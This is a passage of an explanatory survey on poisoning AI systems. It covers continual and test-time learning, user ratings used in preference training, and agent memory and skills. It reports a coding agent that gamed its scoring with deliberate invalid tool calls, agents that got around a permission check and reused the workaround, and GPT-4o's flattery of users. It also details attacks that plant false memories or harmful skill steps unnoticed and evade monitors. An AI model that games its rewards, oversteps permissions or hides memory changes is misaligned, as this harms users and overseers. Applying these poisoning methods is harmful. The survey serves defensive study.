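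They split ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. In the third task, they applied a standard image distortion, such as blur, to every picture in one of the two classes and left the labels correct. A network can then tell the two classes apart by the distortion, without learning what the objects look like. The table shows final accuracy, in percent, on the classes from the other four tasks.

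| Training method | Earlier classes, clean | Earlier classes, poisoned | Later classes, clean | Later classes, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 93.4 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| One task at a time | 62.3 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 50.2 |

Clean pictures kept the damage within the poisoned task when the network trained on all the tasks together, but it had no old pictures to correct it when it trained on one task at a time. The effect was smaller on a set of 100 classes, where accuracy on later tasks fell by 7.4 points. The attacker also needs to control nearly all the pictures in the chosen classes, since distorting 80% of them did much less damage than distorting all of them. Such control is plausible if one supplier provides all the data for a task.

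Checking accuracy on the new task doesn't reveal the attack, because the developer's validation pictures come from the same supplier and have the same distortion. Pawlak and colleagues instead save a checkpoint before each task, measure how much training changes the network's internal responses, and restore the checkpoint if the change is larger than a clean task would cause. This caught 80% of attacks that distorted every class in a task and 60% of those that distorted half of them. It classified 92.3% of all tasks correctly in the first case and 86.2% in the second. Because 92% of the tasks were clean, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%, so false alarms roughly cancelled out the correct detections in the first case and outnumbered them in the second.

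A large change is ambiguous because it may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that is repairing earlier damage. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the result is unusually large, the system discards both updates, so it can lose a clean task next to a poisoned one. With 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the method detected every attack in two image experiments. In the experiment that used a pretrained model, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

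Hu and Duan's guarantee covers a fixed number of poisoned tasks, K, in a long sequence of T tasks. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T, which shrinks as the sequence gets longer unless the attacker keeps poisoning the same share of tasks. They also prove that if the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, a learner that restrains each update by penalising distance from the old weights can't be guaranteed to learn the right model, whatever penalty it uses. This is because the attack can look statistically identical to a real change in the world. In their experiments, stored examples from old tasks helped when attacks were rare, but the learner that relied on them did worse than the ones that used penalties when attacks were frequent.

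### Models that adapt while in use

Some image classifiers keep learning after release. In *test-time adaptation*, a model adjusts some of its weights using the unlabelled pictures people ask it to classify, to cope with changes such as fog or a new camera. If many people share the service, one user's pictures can affect another user's results. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises early attacks that reduced accuracy with only a few malicious pictures.

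Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that these attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions. In one, the attacker needed access to the live weights and other users' pictures. In another, the attacker submitted all the poisoned inputs before adaptation began. Su and colleagues removed these advantages and concluded that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed".

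*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a newer attack that does well under similar restrictions. The attacker knows the original model but not its current weights, its adaptation method or anyone else's pictures, and tries to make the model give a chosen label to any picture that contains a particular pattern. Across three benchmarks and five adaptation methods, between 67% and 97% of such pictures got the attacker's label, compared with less than 4% without an attack. The labels of other pictures stayed close to their usual frequencies, so an operator who monitored those frequencies would notice little. Discarding uncertain inputs didn't help, because the model was more confident about the attacker's pictures than about ordinary ones. Averaging the weights over time reduced the success rate to about 13%, but it rose again to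 about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious pictures.

These figures are weak evidence of lasting change. The attack works when the attacker's pictures are in the same batch as the victim's, and many of these models normalise each picture using statistics from the whole batch. The attacker's pictures can therefore directly change the results for the other pictures, as part of the current input x, even if the weights barely change. Su and colleagues raised the same concern about one of the earlier attacks. A test for poisoning would show the model the pattern again in later batches that contain nothing from the attacker.

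### Limiting drift

An operator can slow the attack by giving each new point less weight. Reducing the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 means an attacker needs 3,000 points instead of 300 to move the detector's centre by 3r, but the detector also takes ten times as long to follow a legitimate change. Limiting each sender's share of the traffic works better, because the bound on how far an attacker can move the centre, ν/(1 − ν), does not grow with time. However, the operator must know which points come from the same sender, and an attacker can hide this by using many accounts or machines.

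An operator can test every new version of the model on a fixed reference set of trusted examples. This can reveal drift that harms ordinary cases, provided the examples don't come from the stream under attack. Pawlak and colleagues' validation pictures did come from that stream. The test won't reveal a change that affects only inputs missing from the set, such as pictures with an attacker's pattern. The set also goes out of date when a website's normal traffic really changes, so a detector that has adapted correctly will start to fail the old test.

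Comparing the model with an old checkpoint can catch drift that is too slow to show between one update and the next. If the operator raises an alarm when the detector's centre is more than 0.5r from its position at the last checkpoint, the 300-point attack would trigger it after about 50 points. But if the operator saves a new checkpoint every day, an attacker who moves the centre 0.4r a day never triggers the alarm and covers 3r in eight days. Never renewing the checkpoint would prevent this, but it would also stop the detector from following an honest change of more than 0.5r. As a compromise, the operator can renew the checkpoint only when someone can confirm the change from outside the data, as the company in the bank account example does by phoning its supplier. For a website, the staff might confirm that they launched a new service that week.

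## Manipulated ratings and rewards

When a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, every user can contribute to the training signal. A rating carries far less information than a planted document, because it is one click about an answer the model wrote. But users can influence which answers they get to rate, so they may be able to use ratings to teach the model something false.

### From a thumbs-up to a weight update

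DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a user who clicks a thumb has usually seen only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method that works with single ratings. The name is short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Each example has a prompt x, an answer y and a rating f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. If both kinds of rating have equal weight, the loss on one example is

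$$L = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\big), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a copy saved before training, so r measures how much more likely the answer has become. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the copy overall. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly σ levels off. The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs-up becomes more likely or one with a thumbs-down becomes less likely, provided the model doesn't move too far from the copy overall.

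Ethayarajh and colleagues treat z₀ as fixed when they calculate the gradient. Writing u for fβ(r − z₀), each step then changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta f\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient at the end of the formula points towards weights that make the answer more likely, and f determines whether training moves towards or away from them. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true.

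The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is largest when u is zero and shrinks as u moves away in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps with noisy ratings, since an answer that has become much less likely despite its thumbs-up may be mislabeled, and it has little effect on KTO training. The factor gives little protection against a new false claim. When training begins, the model and the saved copy are identical, so r is zero for every answer, however absurd, and the factor is at its maximum.

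### False claims from one user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studies an attacker who cannot access the training data but can write prompts and rate answers, like any other user. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up to false answers and a thumbs-down to true ones.

The random choice lets the attacker see the false answer often enough to reward it, while leaving room for the reward to make that answer more likely. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, the attacker can reward it in a fraction p of attempts, and each thumbs-up raises the answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. The expected effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time.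 Two smaller models gave it 47% (Qwen 2.5) and 68% (Zephyr) of the time.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO on 2,000 examples. The attacker's ratings made up 10% of these, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. One of the false claims was that an invented animal, the wag, lives in the jungles of Africa. The model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts. When the researchers wrote the false answers directly into the training data, the rate was 97%. Scores on a short test of general ability barely changed.

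A model that picked at random would score 50%, so Zephyr's 51% shows that it no longer favored the true answer, but doesn't show that it had learned to treat wags as real. On open questions, which gave no options to choose from, an attacker with direct access to the data still succeeded 93% of the time. An attacker who could only rate answers had no effect on open questions about invented animals or false news, even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the planted information. The researchers' poster gives 11% for invented animals and 8% for false news at high volumes of poisoned examples.

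The results were different for insecure code, where the attacker rewarded code that switches off the check that a program is talking to the genuine server. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to make it assert a new fact that contradicts its existing knowledge.

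The training settings may also explain some of the gap between the two kinds of question. For the two-option tests, Hillel and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is 20 times the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. For the open questions, they reduced it to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and went through the data three times instead of once. A higher learning rate can make each poisoned example have a larger effect, as Souly and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

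Hillel and colleagues also ran the attack with DPO on the same data. They describe the effects as comparable to KTO's, but their DPO figures are much lower, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones.

### Why honest ratings barely dilute the attack

Hillel and colleagues tested whether one malicious user's ratings have little effect when mixed with everyone else's, which they say developers often assume. They used false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had dropped 9%. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before training on poisoned examples, 80.7% after the usual 200, and 73% after 100 mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples.

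This fits the earlier account of number and proportion, in which clean examples counteract an attack only if they train the opposite behaviour. Averaging protects a model when many people rate the same thing. If 1,000 users rate answers about the capital of France and one lies, the other 999 outweigh the lie. But an attacker who makes up an animal is probably the only person rating answers about it, and thousands of honest ratings of recipes and essays do little to correct what the model learns about that animal.

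Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed what happens when people rate the same answers and disagree. With equal weights for both kinds of rating, a KTO update makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the minority's. DPO can favour the minority's answer, but only if the original model already made it much more likely than the majority's. With β at 0.1 and a 60% majority, it would have to be more than about 58 times as likely. So a dishonest minority might be able to stop DPO from correcting an existing bad behaviour, but would find it harder to introduce a new one if the majority rates honestly.

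A more general result applies to raters who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they actually want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such rater can be enough to make existing methods produce a substantially misaligned model. It also shows that any method that removes the incentive to misreport must perform k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters, though a method that only approximately removes it can do better.

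The dilution experiment's conditions were very different from those of a commercial chatbot. It used a 7-billion-parameter model, simulated honest users and two-option questions. The attacker supplied about 1% of the examples, whereas 100 ratings out of 10 million would be 0.001%. The attack might still work at that scale if it depends on the number of malicious ratings rather than their share, but Hillel and colleagues did not test anything close to it.

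### Control over labels or whole examples

Paid annotators and dataset suppliers can have more control over training data than ordinary users. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who can rewrite entire preference examples, including the prompt and both answers. In one attack, 3% of the examples rewarded answers that mentioned a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with a particular phrase. Across 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80.

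Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest, but the larger of the two Yi 1.5 models resisted better than the smaller. The effect also depended heavily on the trigger. Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla about 6 points more often when the trigger was an everyday question, but 97 points more often when it was a rare word in capitals. This fits the idea that ordinary examples weaken a backdoor only when they contain its trigger.

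For the everyday trigger, Fu and colleagues also fitted a line relating the logarithm of the name's frequency to the share of poisoned examples. For the same model and name, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. They kept the dataset's size fixed, so the effect of the number of poisoned examples can't be separated from that of their proportion. A version of DPO designed for random labelling errors gave little protection against a second attack, which made answers less helpful or less harmless. It reduced the attack's average success only from 30.0 to 28.6, probably because an attacker's errors aren't random.

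An annotator may be able to change only the label that says which answer is better. The model that developers train to predict such labels, called a *reward model*, gives each answer a score r so that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big)$$

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2026), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues asked how few labels an attacker must flip to produce a particular reward model. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels affect it only through one total per feature. In a dataset with 160,800 pairs and a few thousand features, many sets of flips give the same totals, so the attacker can choose the smallest set. A larger dataset gives the attacker more sets to choose from.

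In tests on real models, the researchers started with an existing attack that makes a chatbot's answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels, or about 8,000 in the dataset of 160,800 pairs. Their method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% but also weakened the attack. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, answers became 27% longer instead of 55%. Even with this reduction, the attack would require thousands of flipped labels, far more than the 100 or 200 examples in Hillel and colleagues' study, because it is meant to change answers on every subject.

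According to *GREAT* (2025), which studies backdoors with emotional triggers, earlier successful attacks poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data. More recent work focuses on how an attacker chooses examples. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can flip labels in an existing dataset but cannot add comparisons, and notes that the effect of a flip on the final model is hard to predict. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need many of them. It also cites an attack that flips a small, carefully chosen subset of existing labels.

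Some training avoids preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that an attacker has no labels to corrupt if a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking a mathematical result. This is useful for mathematics and code, but no fixed rule can decide whether an email is tactful. This protection also assumes that the developer trusts the computers that generate the answers. Outsiders who run some of these computers can poison the training through the answers.

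### Companies that learn from live use

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. These ratings were one of several signals, and OpenAI tested each new model before release, including on a small group of users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, learns much faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of their scheme, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if they don't, while showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with a probability p of acceptance has an expected reward of

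$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so training favours showing it when p is above 25%. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. A user who accepts 200 bad suggestions in two hours would account for about 6 in every million requests. That sounds negligible, but Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that it might not be if few other people write the same kind of code.

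Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for significant regressions. Cursor trains on large batches because the signal is noisy. Even without an attacker, Composer learned to exploit the way it was scored. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by deliberately making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those requests as failures.

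*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another live product, whose developers trained a reward model to predict when users would react to an answer with "Love". Across ten past updates, the predicted rate of "Love" reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The developers still combine the reward model with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

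OpenAI's post and Cursor's post on Composer describe testing each new version before release. Neither these posts nor Cursor's post on its edit-suggesting model mentions a limit on how much one account's ratings can count. The companies may keep such limits secret, since publishing a limit would help attackers stay below it. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to create 100 poisoned examples. Robust averaging could also reduce the influence of unusual ratings.

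### Flattery and deliberate poisoning

After OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback four days later. It believes that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to long-term satisfaction.

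OpenAI does not attribute the problem to malicious users. It approved the update because the tests looked good and trial users liked the model, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI was like the finance manager who approves the wrong account number, except that there was no fraudster. It has since added tests for flattery and said it would block releases over such behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

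Those tests wouldn't catch a false claim about one obscure subject, and a cap on each account wouldn't stop millions of honest users from rewarding flattery. A developer who suspects poisoning can retrain the model without the suspect accounts' ratings. If those few accounts caused the change, it should disappear, but a change caused by users' general preference for flattery would remain.

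## Planted entries in an agent's memory and skills

A poisoned rating does nothing until the developer's next training run. An agent that keeps notes can change in the middle of an ordinary task, because its runtime saves new text without any training. To profit from this, an attacker has to cause a write, control what the agent writes, get the entry back into the context window in a later session, and have the agent act on it. The chance of success is a product:

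$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Here "written" means that an entry is saved to memory and keeps the attacker's meaning. If each probability is 80%, the attack works about half the time. Published success rates often cover only one or two of these probabilities.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers a write and what decides its content.

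| Channel | Trigger | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself |
| Standing retention policy | Any text the agent reads during a task | The model's judgement of whether the text fits the policy |
| Summarising | A full context window or the end of a session | The model, following a summarising prompt |
| Turning a task into a skill | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a success | The model's judgement that the procedure is reusable |

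Explicit instructions to remember something are supposed to come from the user, and the agent follows them without evaluating the content. But the model can mistake an instruction in a web page for one from the user. In a delayed version of this attack, the planted text tells the agent to save an entry if the user says yes. The agent asks a harmless question, the user says yes, and the agent saves the entry after a genuine message from the user.

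A retention policy is the part of the system prompt (the operator's standing text at the start of every session) that tells an agent what to save. Its weakness is that it is vague, as in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that was told roughly to save relevant or important information. A supplier's new account number fits that description, so the text containing it doesn't need to include an instruction to save it. A made-up record of a successful past task also fits if it is formatted like the agent's own records. The agent may store it as experience and later repeat the steps.

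The summarisation prompt usually doesn't include an instruction to separate outside text from what the user said. If a document repeats a claim in several wordings, the claim looks important and is likely to end up in the summary. The attacker can also make the document long enough to fill the context window, which triggers the summary while the claim is still in the window. If the summary leaves out the source, the claim can later pass for something the user said, a form of provenance laundering.

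An agent that writes its own skills copies the steps of a task it has just finished into a skill file, including any step that came from a planted document. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves the file without inspecting its content.

### Why Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, to test these channels. In each case the agent carries out a task that contains planted text, such as reading a document or an email. A second model then checks whether the agent's memory holds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Finally, the agent is asked a related question in a new session, to see whether the entry affects its behaviour. The table gives both results in percent. "Used" counts only cases where the agent had written the entry.

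| Attack | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, used | Hermes, written | Hermes, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Command tied to the user's reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| Made-up past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Step planted in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |
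| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with default settings, so the gap must come from the software around the model.

Dash and colleagues point to three differences in design. Hermes had a more permissive retention policy, which probably explains why it stored 64.5% of the plausible false facts while OpenClaw stored 8.3%. Hermes also condensed its memory when it reached 2,200 characters, or fewer than 400 words, which an attacker can easily reach. Finally, Hermes copied its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry was always present, while OpenClaw searched its memory only when the model called a search tool. Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents rather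 than changing one setting at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributed.

These choices also have benefits. An agent that saves freely and always has its notes available should do better on long projects, and a company that restricts saving and access to notes will have to repeat itself more often. MPBench doesn't measure how much these restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness.

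For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers put the planted text in the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it. They labelled it as outside data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. The high rates on Hermes suggest that telling a model to distrust a text is not enough to keep it out of memory.

### False facts without instructions

Dash and colleagues also tested four existing prompt-injection defences on the planted texts. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to look for injections. It detected 68% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, detected 38%. DataFilter detected 23% but raised false alarms on 53% of harmless texts, which is worse than random guessing.

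Results depended heavily on whether the planted text contained a recognisable command or a giveaway pattern. PromptArmor detected 84% of the texts that did, but only 43% of the false facts, made-up successes and planted skill steps. Suppose a document about the office network includes the statement that staff regularly have to re-enter their passwords on a certain website to stay connected. This is true in some offices, and a detector can't determine from the sentence whether the website belongs to the company or to a thief, just as it can't determine whether a supplier has really changed banks.

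Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of these inconspicuous texts from 18% to 47%. But its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%, which would be about five a day for someone who gets 100 emails a day, and it became slightly worse at spotting commands. Retraining might teach a detector which subjects attackers tend to lie about, but it can't teach it whether a particular statement is true. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent may store, and whose information it may rely on, when the agent writes to memory.

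### Memories that wait for a related question

Many of the planted texts in MPBench came from fixed templates. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent attacker, who searched for one reusable text that would make an assistant store whatever false memory the attacker put in the text. One language model proposed versions, another suggested why the failed ones had failed, and the cycle repeated. The attacker needed no access to the victim's memory and only had to get the text into a document that the victim would show the assistant.

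The false memory also has to come back at the right time. Many memory systems convert each entry and each new question into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and fetch the entries whose embeddings are most similar to that of the question. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore reworded the memory m to bring it closer to a set Q of questions that the victim might plausibly ask:

$$\tilde{m} = \arg\max_{m' \in C(m)} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{sim}\big(e(m'), e(q)\big)$$

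C(m) is the set of rewordings that keep the meaning, e gives the embedding, and sim measures similarity.

The researchers tested 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. 500 of the memories concerned the user, such as their preferences or beliefs, and 200 concerned actions, such as where to upload files. The researchers tested later use separately by placing false memories in the assistant's store themselves, because a model that rarely stored any would have left too few to study. The table shows percentages for assistants that write their own memories. The last two columns count only sessions on a related subject in which the memory was in the context window.

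| Model | Preference or belief written | Action written | Used in conversation | Used in agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

A model can resist false memories when storing them but not when using them, or the reverse. GPT-5.4 stored almost everything, but the false memory influenced fewer than half of its conversations. Sonnet 4.6 stored very few false memories about actions, often refusing openly, but it acted on 60% of those already in its memory. It seems to have scrutinized a document more closely than its own notes.

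Some of the difference comes from the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers arranged documents and memory tools as Claude's or Gemini's developers do. Write rates were also lower when a separate program decided what to keep. On GPT-5.5, for example, the rate for false preferences and beliefs was 75% instead of 99.8%.

The false memories were mostly loaded only when a related subject came up. A separate model chose which memories to load, and it picked the false one in 90% to 98% of related sessions and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. The 3% must be Sonnet 4.6's, since it stored the fewest false memories about actions.

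Pulipaka and colleagues then tried attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had selected these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the counts show that the live services were vulnerable but don't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. The researchers used a program to improve the wording of a warning over many rounds, and the final version kept false preferences and beliefs out of the memory of Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. On Kimi, it reduced the write rate to 6%, but an attacker who optimised the attack text against the new prompt raised the rate back to 65%.

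### Writing to memory without the user noticing

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, said nothing to the user that revealed it, and later acted on it. They required silence because a user who sees the agent announce that it has saved a new bank account, for example, can object. Their attacker sends one email and never sees the result.

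They trained a language model to write such emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent. The model was rewarded when an email got the memory stored without a visible sign. They then tested it on 56 new cases. Some agents were going through the inbox at a user's request, while others were checking it in the background on a schedule and would contact the user only if something seemed to need attention.

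With GPT-5.4, 87.5% of the emails succeeded against OpenClaw when it was working in the background and 75% when it was acting on a user's request. For an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71% and 48%. Five types of handwritten attack email never succeeded with either model. The low rates for OpenClaw in MPBench may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to the agent's resistance, although the two studies also used different models.

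Wordier models revealed the attack more often. When a user had asked for help, MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98% of cases but failed to mention it in only 21%, because its replies tended to include its private reasoning. Developers regard such leaks as faults, and fixing them will make this kind of attack harder for users to spot unless the software itself reports memory changes.

Two other monitors also missed many of the attacks. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent.

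### How clean memories compete with planted ones

Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so a hospital's agent can learn from every doctor's questions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked such agents using only an ordinary user's access. Their method, MINJA, is meant to make the agent confuse one patient with another. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data are now under patient B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the question and reasoning in memory. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, until the question looks ordinary but the stored reasoning still switches the patients. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves similar past cases as examples and copies the switch.

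Across several agents and tasks, MINJA got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and led the agent to follow the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a medical records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory started with six clean records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 7% and 0%, respectively.

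The agent used up to three past records as examples. When the memory started out empty, all of them came from the attacker. When the memory held clean records, those could take some of the three places. Fetching more records brought in more of the planted ones. With six clean and four planted records in memory, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6% with three examples to 20% with five and 38% with ten, which was enough to include all ten records.

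Sunil and colleagues argue that the attack would be much harder against a real hospital's memory, with perhaps millions of records, but that depends on which records those are.

A million clean records about other patients would do little to protect a patient the agent has never handled, because the planted records would still match that patient most closely. Clean ratings and clean training documents have the same limitation.

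The retest was also small, with one pair of patients and two older, fairly weak models. In the example Sunil and colleagues print, the shortened question still contains the remark about the switched patients. Dong and colleagues kept shortening the question until the remark was gone, which makes a planted record more similar to an ordinary question, so the agent is more likely to retrieve it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) suggests that clean memories are not a reliable defence. Each agent had a memory of a five-day working week, with no malicious entries, before the paper's GhostWriter attack began. The agents still stored the planted content 98% of the time on average, and it affected their behaviour 60% of the time. The lowest rate, 28%, was for a memory design called ExpeL with a Llama model. ExpeL presents memories to the model as earlier examples, not as established facts.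 MINJA's records are also examples, so clean examples can outweigh them, but memory may contain nothing that contradicts a planted statement about a new supplier.

### Why skills are a more serious target

Like the earlier skill for updating suppliers' bank details, a poisoned skill directs what the agent does in every matching task, including tasks the attacker knew nothing about. This makes skills the more serious target, although they are not easier to poison. In MPBench, planting a step in a skill worked on Hermes from start to finish about 36% of the time, compared with about 70% for the command tied to the user's reply.

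Hermes also revises its skills after using them, and it treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. For example, a skill for paying invoices might include a planted step that emails each invoice to an outside address for "verification". The step never fails, so after a few payments the agent might revise the skill to use the reference number from the reply in a later step. Removing the planted step would then break the skill. The agent treats the lack of errors as evidence that sending the email was right, when it shows only that the email was sent.

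Dash and colleagues describe this loop as a vulnerability, but their benchmark doesn't follow a skill through repeated revisions. It is still unknown how quickly a planted step becomes entrenched, or whether some revisions remove it by chance.

An agent can save and reuse an unsafe skill without an attacker's involvement. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both get around a permission check to finish a job. One keeps no record of the workaround, while the other gets a high score for the job, saves the workaround as a general repair skill, and uses it on later jobs. If a developer trains a new model on records of those jobs, the model can learn the workaround in its weights, and deleting the skill's text file will no longer remove it.

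### Poisoning a skill through records of past work

Some systems write skills from *trajectories*, records of the steps an agent took on a task and how the task turned out. SkillClaw collects trajectories from many users. A language model looks for useful patterns in them, updates the skill and sends the new version to all users. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who is a user and contributes trajectories but cannot edit the skill itself.

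The attack works only if the attacker's records get into the collection, the model attributes the result to the attacker's step, and the step remains after the records are rewritten as a skill. Chen and colleagues took records of real spreadsheet tasks and added an obstacle, then the attacker's step, then a successful result. They tested four kinds of harmful step: sending confidential data to an outsider, deleting source files, downloading software from the attacker's source and switching off safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins and examined only the text of the resulting skill, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would carry out the steps.

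With 3 poisoned records among 30, the step ended up in the skill in 546 of 600 trials. The rate varied with the model that wrote the skill, from 70 of 100 trials for GPT-5.4 to all 100 for DeepSeek V3.2 and one of the Qwen models.

In a smaller test with 30 records, one poisoned record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21 and three in all 25. Three poisoned records among 100 succeeded in 22 of 25. The number of poisoned records again seems to matter more than their proportion. Here the reason is that the model is supposed to ignore one-off events and keep what recurs, and two matching records are enough to look like a pattern.

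The step also got into the skill more often when it looked useful. When the researchers inserted it in one place without connecting it to the outcome, it got in in only 8 of 25 trials. When they connected it to success, it got in every time.

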